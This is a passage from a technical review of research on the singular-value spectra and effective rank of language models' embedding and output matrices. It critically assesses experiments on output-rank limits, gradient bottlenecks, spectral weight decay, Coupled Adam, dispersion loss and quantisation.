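An abrupt drop in rank may be harmful even if a gradual one is not, because the layers have time to adapt to a slow change. The low-rank run may also have had a long mean row, as the other OLMo models seem to. In that case its predictions never depended on the dominant direction, and the run does not show what happens when a matrix loses directions that matter. Measuring the centred matrices would settle whether this is so. Width may also matter, since the saturating Pythia models include widths up to 1,024,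 while Pythia-14M has a width of only 128.

Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that parallel attention is the cause, but a single pair of runs can't establish this. They also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's matrix was much higher than in their own 14M models, so the size of the weights may be more useful to investigate than the rank.

*Linger and Lose* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of failure, in which models with low-precision weights lose factual knowledge late in training. Using Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, on the embedding matrix and output head alone prevented the collapse. Using it only on the other layers merely delayed the decline. Reducing the output head's learning rate tenfold kept the rows for month names small, at 2.5 compared with 18.6 in the model before its collapse, but lowering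 this rate partway through training only postponed the failure. These results suggest that the embedding and output matrices contribute to the failure, but do not show that their rank is the problem. The failure may also have little in common with Pythia's.

### Spectral signatures as a proxy for performance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what weight spectra reveal. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, they describe the shape of a model's spectra as a meaningful proxy for broad performance trends. Their result does not contradict the findings about the unembedding matrix, because they use seven attention and feed-forward matrices from each layer and leave out the embedding and unembedding matrices.

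They don't measure effective rank either. They sort the n eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values, from largest to smallest, take the top half (k = n/2), and compute

α = 1 + k / (log(λ₁/λ_{k+1}) + … + log(λ_k/λ_{k+1}))

A small α means that the largest eigenvalues are far above the middle of the spectrum. In one example, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, a model fine-tuned from it, both have an α of about 2.85. At that value, the geometric mean of the top half of the eigenvalues is about 1.7 times the median eigenvalue. A model's signature is the list of α values for all its layers and matrix types, and two models count as similar if their α values rise and fall at the same depths.

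To predict a model's benchmark scores, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures, giving more similar models more weight. They tested this on 499 open models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. In each of 100 random splits, they used half the models to predict the scores of the other half. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71, the average error was 1.95 points. A method that uses the models' activations had an error of 3.14 points on MMLU but did better on two of the other three tests.

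These predictions could work by identifying which models share a base model. Many open models are fine-tuned from the same few base models, so a random split puts models with the same base in both the training and test sets. In another experiment, the signature identified the base model of 98% of 128 fine-tuned models. A model's nearest neighbours are therefore likely to share its base model, and their scores will be similar for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two activation-based methods, but not with the average score of other models that share the same base.

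They did test predictions within two families, using fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base model. The predicted and true rankings correlated significantly in seven of eight cases, all except MMLU in the Llama 2 13B family. This suggests that the signature contains some information beyond the base model. But some models within a family can also be more closely related than others, such as several fine-tuned from the same fine-tuned model.

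The signature also changes little when performance does. In the training run that Zhang and colleagues followed, it settled after about 16,000 steps, and fine-tuning barely altered it, so it is unlikely to show whether a model is still improving or has begun to saturate. Predicting scores for a model family not in the reference set would be a stricter test of whether the shape of the spectrum reflects quality or only the family a model comes from.

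## Experiments that set the rank and measure the effect

Batch size and weight decay change the effective rank only as one side effect among many. A more direct experiment fixes the rank of the output matrix in advance and trains the rest of the model with it. Godey and Artzi did this with eight models of about 2 billion parameters and found that lower ranks slowed learning. They attribute this to the gradients passing back through the output layer, rather than to the limit on which distributions a model can express. Their evidence for the slowdown is stronger than their evidence for this explanation.

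### How the output matrix narrows the gradient

The layers learn about the error in a prediction, p − y (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer), only through the hidden state h:

gradient for h = Wᵀ(p − y)

The result has d numbers instead of V. Any part of p − y that is perpendicular to all d columns of W disappears.

Suppose the toy model for "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold" gives each token a probability of 25%, and the correct token is "warm". The error is (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying it by Wᵀ gives (−1, 1). Gradient descent moves h in the opposite direction, (1, −1). Adding all of (1, −1) to h raises the logit of "warm" by 2 but that of "hot" by 6, and lowers "cool" by 2 and "cold" by 6. The gradient is still exact, because the part of the error removed by Wᵀ corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in h could produce while W stays fixed.

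The singular values of W also affect this feedback:

Wᵀ(p − y) = s₁(u₁·(p − y))v₁ + s₂(u₂·(p − y))v₂ + …

Even if W has full rank, a direction with a small singular value passes little gradient to the layers below W, which hold most of a large model's parameters. A direction that gives every token the same score passes none, because the entries of p − y sum to zero. This restriction doesn't apply to W itself, because its gradient, (p − y)hᵀ, includes the complete error.

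Godey and Artzi also derive a limit on how much one training step can change a whole table of logits, HWᵀ. If the step changes H by ΔH and W by ΔW, then

change in logits = ΔH·Wᵀ + H·ΔWᵀ + ΔH·ΔWᵀ

The last term is negligible for a small step, and each of the other two has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d to first order. (The limit also holds exactly, because the change is the difference between two tables of rank at most d.)

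If every logit could move freely, the steepest way to reduce the loss would be to change the logits in proportion to the errors in each context. The table of these errors, with a row for each context and a column for each token, can have rank close to V. Suppose k contexts each have a single next token in the training text, and the token is different for each context. For example, "down to" might always precede "earth". In the columns for those k tokens, each of the k rows has one negative entry, p − 1 for its correct token, where p is the predicted probability, and the other entries are positive. If k is less than V, the positive entries in each row add up to less than the size of the negative one. A square matrix with this property is invertible, so the table has rank at least k.

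High rank alone doesn't make the mismatch large. In Pythia-1B, capturing 99.9% of the gradient took up to 30,000 directions in a batch of 500,000 tokens, but fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70%. Godey and Artzi acknowledge that their theory proves some compression is inevitable but doesn't prove it is severe.

A model that could adjust every logit in every context independently would be a lookup table, and nothing it learned about one context would carry over to another. Any model that generalises will therefore have some of this mismatch, and only an experiment can show whether a narrower output layer makes learning worse.

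### Eight models with different output ranks

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same body of six Llama-style layers of width 4,096. They replaced the output matrix with a product AB, where A is V × r, B is r × 4,096, and V is the vocabulary size of 49,152 tokens. The output rank r doubled from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Each model was trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

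The full-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the rank-32 model, about one sixteenth of the training. The validation losses of all eight models stayed in order of rank throughout. After 11 billion tokens, the test results were:

| Output rank | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 42.0% |
| 64 | 129.7 | 45.2% |
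| 128 | 73.2 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 47.9 | 49.1% |
| 512 | 43.3 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 50.4% |
| 2,048 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 50.8% |

Limiting the head's rank reduces accuracy mostly at ranks far below the width of current language models. Average accuracy rises by 8.3 points between ranks 32 and 1,024, but by only 0.4 points between 1,024 and 4,096. This fits the earlier experiment with rank-limited heads on frozen models, where performance also began to drop below a rank of about 1,000. Here the layers could adapt to the narrow head during training, so freezing them does not fully explain the earlier result.

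Godey and Artzi emphasise that the benefit continues up to the highest rank, citing a gap of 0.55 points between ranks 2,048 and 4,096 in a weighted average of the tests. The gap is 0.26 points in the plain average in the table, and after 5 billion tokens the rank-2,048 model was very slightly ahead on both averages. With one run per rank, the benchmark scores are not enough to show whether going from rank 2,048 to 4,096 helps, though the consistent order of the validation losses suggests that it does.

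The design has several other weaknesses:

- **The factorised head.** Training a product AB differs from training a single matrix. Weight decay on two factors puts extra pressure on the weak directions of their product, as it does in attention layers. Godey and Artzi describe every head as factorised and report no comparison with an ordinary one.
- **The number of parameters.** The rank-32 head has about 1.7 million parameters and the rank-4,096 head about 218 million. Godey and Artzi argue that this difference, around a tenth of the whole model, is too small to explain the gaps.
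- **The learning rate.** They list a single learning rate for all eight models, and the best rate may depend on the rank.
- **The depth.** Six layers are very few for a model with 2 billion parameters. A deeper model might organise its final hidden states differently.
- **The length of training.** Each model saw between five and six tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under a common rule for using computing power efficiently. A faster start doesn't guarantee a much better result after long training.

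None of these makes the large differences at low ranks implausible. But the experiment can't show why the differences occur, because reducing r limits both the distributions a model can express and the gradients that reach its layers. At rank 32, either limit could be severe. Godey and Artzi don't report the effective rank of the trained heads, which would show how many of the available directions each model used. Anyone can measure it using the research checkpoints that *Gradient Bottleneck* offers for download.

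### A language that repeats one token

To separate the two limits, Godey and Artzi designed an artificial language called SpamLang. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen token to the end, so after the first token the right prediction is always the current token. Two dimensions are enough to express this rule for any vocabulary size, but only with extremely large logits. Their model's width of 576 is enough to express it with logits of ordinary size.

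They trained a 30-layer model with 106 million non-embedding parameters, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. With small vocabularies, the model learned the rule at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew, the model became more sensitive to the learning rate, and with the largest vocabularies it did not converge properly at any rate they tried. Given a first token, the model with a vocabulary of 16,384 repeated it correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,768 it often inserted other tokens, and with 131,072 it produced mostly wrong ones.

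Limited expressivity can't explain this failure. It is less clear whether the gradient bottleneck does, because data per token also shrank as the vocabulary grew. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary, each token occurred about 300 times. But every sequence repeats its token 64 times, so those occurrences came from only about five sequences per token, compared with 625 in the smallest vocabulary. Training therefore had very few chances to distinguish each token's row from the others.

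Tying the embedding and output matrices made little difference, which counts against this alternative explanation because a tied model hardly needs to learn anything about individual tokens. Random vectors in 576 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the model could give the right token the highest logit by passing the input vector through to the output and scaling it up. Training still did not produce this solution. A cleaner test would fix the vocabulary and the training data and vary only the rank of the output matrix.

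### What a loss of 95 to 99% means

Godey and Artzi claim that the output layer destroys 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm. Using 10,000 web documents and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, they split the error p − y into a part inside the space spanned by the columns of W and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part, which never reaches the earlier layers, had 95 to 99% of the length of the whole error.

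The surviving part has about 14 to 31% of the original length, not 1 to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up. This fraction equals the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the whole error, so the cosines Godey and Artzi report, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, restate the same finding.

The figure also needs a baseline. If the columns of W spanned a random d-dimensional subspace, simple arithmetic gives the expected result for a V-dimensional error:

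share of the length lost ≈ √(1 − d/V)

cosine with the original ≈ √(d/V)

With d = 4,096 and V = 128,256, projecting onto a random subspace would remove a component with about 98% of the original length and leave a cosine of about 0.18. The removed share of the length would be 99% for GPT-2 small and 97% for a width of 8,192 with the same vocabulary size. Random subspaces therefore reproduce most of the reported range and the finding that wider models lose less. In OLMo2-1B, the share lost also stayed nearly constant throughout training.

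In this measurement, a trained output matrix preserves the error little better than a random one. A much better matrix is possible in principle. In Pythia-1B, which has a width of 2,048, a subspace of 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture 70% of the gradient. But the output matrix is trained to produce good predictions, and the same directions determine how much of the gradient it preserves.

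The length of the error also doesn't measure how much a model has left to learn. Suppose 100 tokens are equally likely in some context, and a model gives each of them exactly 1%. Its predictions are perfect, yet the error p − y has a length of 0.995 for any single next token. These errors cancel when averaged over many occurrences of the context. Most of what the output layer discards could be noise of this kind.

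Godey and Artzi come closer to measuring the effect with another test. They took batches of 1,024 tokens and moved the logits either directly along the error or in the direction produced by updating the hidden states. For the same total movement of the logits, the direct route reduced the loss by orders of magnitude more. The gap narrowed as width increased, and two Pythia models of the same width but different sizes gave nearly identical curves. However, the comparison favours the direct route because that route lets each position move towards its own observed token without having to generalise.

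Godey and Artzi also examined which tokens the surviving feedback raises in GPT-2 models. For the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the feedback for "Wayne" also raised "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". The feedback for "May" raised other months, but also "Might" and "Must", which relate to another meaning of the word. The feedback for "1907" raised nearby years and fragments such as "metry". They describe this as dilution and noise. Raising other months seems useful, since they fit the same context, but raising "Must" after "born on" does not.

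If the compression is the main obstacle to learning, reducing it should help. Godey and Artzi tried three remedies: pushing the columns of W to be perpendicular, penalising the mismatch between the actual and ideal changes in the logits, and replacing the backward pass with feedback alignment, which uses different weights to send errors back. All three slowed training. These attempts were preliminary, so the results don't refute the explanation, but they don't support it either. Output layers such as the mixture of softmaxes don't avoid the problem, because any smooth function of a d-dimensional hidden state can pass back at most d independent directions of feedback.

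*Token Geometry* (Shah, 2026) takes a related approach, treating the gradients of the embedding and output matrices as different in kind from those of the layers. It proposes an optimiser, Ember, that exploits this difference, and reports gains in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such gains would show that these two matrices benefit from special treatment, but not that the loss of gradients on the way to the layers limits learning.

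### Lowering effective rank with spectral weight decay

Instead of fixing the rank, a developer can add a penalty that makes the spectrum more uneven, so that training determines how many directions remain. The spectral weight decay of Andriianov and colleagues subtracts the same amount from each of a matrix's singular values, whereas ordinary weight decay multiplies them all by the same factor and so leaves their ratios unchanged. For singular values of 10 and 0.1, subtracting 0.01 from each raises their ratio from 100 to 111, while reducing each by 1% keeps it at 100. Over many steps of subtraction, the weak directions shrink towards zero.

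This corresponds to a penalty on the sum of the singular values. To avoid computing an SVD at every training step, Andriianov and colleagues approximate the correction with five iterations of an approximate method. In a LLaMA-style model with 257 million parameters, the penalty reduced the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%.

Spectral weight decay also made the models easier to compress. In a model with 124 million parameters, truncating each attention and feed-forward matrix at its own effective rank compressed the model 1.43-fold and raised the loss from 3.113 to 3.149. A method that also accounts for the layers' inputs gave a loss of 3.133 at almost the same size. Truncating further made the predictions much worse. When the loss was allowed to rise by 4%, a model with 500 million parameters could be compressed 1.89-fold if trained with spectral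 weight decay, compared with 1.14-fold for ordinary weight decay.

These figures all exclude the embedding matrix, which also serves as the output matrix in these models. Andriianov and colleagues left it out because the penalty barely changed its effective rank, and truncating it even at that rank sharply degraded the model. The rule that a matrix can be truncated at its effective rank therefore doesn't hold for the embedding matrix.

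The shape of the matrix may explain the weak response. In the 257-million-parameter model, the embedding matrix has 50,304 rows and 1,024 columns. If its entries were random with standard deviation σ, its singular values would lie between about 192σ and 256σ, while those of a similarly random square matrix of width 1,024 would range from near 0 to 64σ. Subtracting the same small amount from every singular value would hardly affect the embedding matrix but would reduce many of the square matrix's smallest ones to zero.

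The damage from truncation is harder to interpret, because truncating a tied matrix changes both the vectors the first layer receives and the logits. The frozen-model experiments also suggest that a low-rank output matrix trained to reduce the loss might do far better than a truncated one of the same rank.

How much the loss rises when the rank is lowered also depends on how a model is trained. Reducing the effective rank raised the loss more steeply with the Muon optimiser than with Adam. The penalty worked less well when it was applied only after ordinary pretraining. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the effective rank of a 124-million-parameter model fell by 15.9%, but the loss rose by 2.46%.

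A lower rank can even help when the training data are unreliable. Andriianov and colleagues assigned random labels to 60% of a small set of handwritten digits, then trained a classifier on the whole set. With spectral weight decay it classified 63.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 45.8% with ordinary weight decay. They suggest that the penalty limits how many wrong labels a network can memorise. The same limit could also prevent a language model from learning the many rare facts it needs.

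### Coupled Adam and the mean row

Other researchers have tried to spread embeddings more evenly. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) changed the optimiser for a tied embedding matrix, and so acted directly on its weights. Adam scales each token's updates separately, which favours rare tokens and shifts the mean row. Coupled Adam instead uses the average of these scales over the vocabulary, so the output-side updates sum to zero across all rows.

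For a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, they compared three optimisers for the embedding matrix:

| Optimiser | Length of mean row divided by average row length | Smallest singular value divided by largest | Partition-function isotropy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.82 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 1.7% | 0.83 | 2.97 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.02 | 7.4% | 0.98 | 3.00 |

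Coupled Adam gave a more even spectrum and a lower loss than Adam, but across the table a more even spectrum didn't always come with a lower loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum produced the most even matrix by both the ratio of singular values and isotropy, yet its loss was higher than Coupled Adam's. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also varied the size of Coupled Adam's updates over a wide range. Isotropy fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99.

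The ratio of singular values also gives little information about the rest of the spectrum. A mean row whose length is 0.82 times the average row length produces a dominant singular value by itself, so removing the mean row could account for the whole improvement. Coupled Adam also changes how quickly the model learns rare tokens relative to common ones, which could lower the loss regardless of any change in the geometry.

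In larger models, Coupled Adam's effect on loss depended on the length of training. With about 20 tokens per parameter, it raised the loss from 2.433 to 2.448 in a 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 2.257 to 2.273 in a 2.6-billion-parameter model. With four times as many tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.001 and 0.002. Each comparison used a single pair of runs, so differences that small are not reliable evidence of an improvement. Coupled Adam improved results more consistently on tests of word similarity. In the largest model, the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and people's ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

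### Spreading out the hidden states

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, use "token embeddings" to mean the hidden states after each layer, not the embedding matrix. They found that in small models the hidden states within a text point in increasingly similar directions from layer to layer, and that this happens less in larger models. The same difference appeared in four models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers, so it doesn't depend on the model width d.

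Their dispersion loss is an extra training penalty that grows when hidden states in the same text point in similar directions. It contains no term for the singular values of any weight matrix. They first applied it while training released models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Adding the penalty raised the average score on ten tests from 34.95 to 35.61 for GPT-2 small and from 45.93 to 47.45 for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with the same training without it.

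They then trained the Qwen3-0.6B architecture from scratch on 156 billion tokens. With the penalty, the average of ten scores rose from 34.84 to 36.01, though four of the scores got worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points, while the other nine scores rose by about 0.5 points on average. They report no estimate of variation between from-scratch runs, so the repeated experiments on released models are better evidence that the penalty helps. Neither set of results shows the effect of raising the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

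### When rounding raises the stable rank

A higher rank can also be a sign of damage. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, study training that stores numbers with very few bits. Their theory concerns the table of token vectors in a batch of text and the gradients computed from it. This table repeats a token's vector each time the token occurs, so its spectrum differs from that of the embedding matrix, which contains each token once.

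They assume that token frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most frequent token occurring in proportion to 1/k^α, where α > 1. If the token vectors have equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, the strongest singular values of the batch table fall as 1/k^(α/2). The embedding matrix could still have a nearly flat spectrum, because random vectors of equal length satisfy the same assumptions. In this theory, an uneven spectrum comes from how often tokens occur, not from similarities in their meaning.

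Rounding adds errors that spread over many directions. In the example matrix with one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1, suppose the errors add 0.2 to every squared singular value. The sum of squares rises from 199 to 219 and the largest square from 100 to 100.2, so the stable rank rises from 1.99 to 2.19. It rises although the matrix contains no new information and the errors have partly obscured its weak directions. Huang and colleagues argue that this partial loss makes training with four-bit numbers unstable, and report that experiments with GPT-2 and TinyLlama agree with the theory.

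Their argument fits Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that the smallest models with a low effective rank degraded most under quantisation. When a few directions are very strong, the weak ones are closer in size to the rounding errors. Comparing the stable rank before and after rounding would then make the damaged matrix look better than the original.
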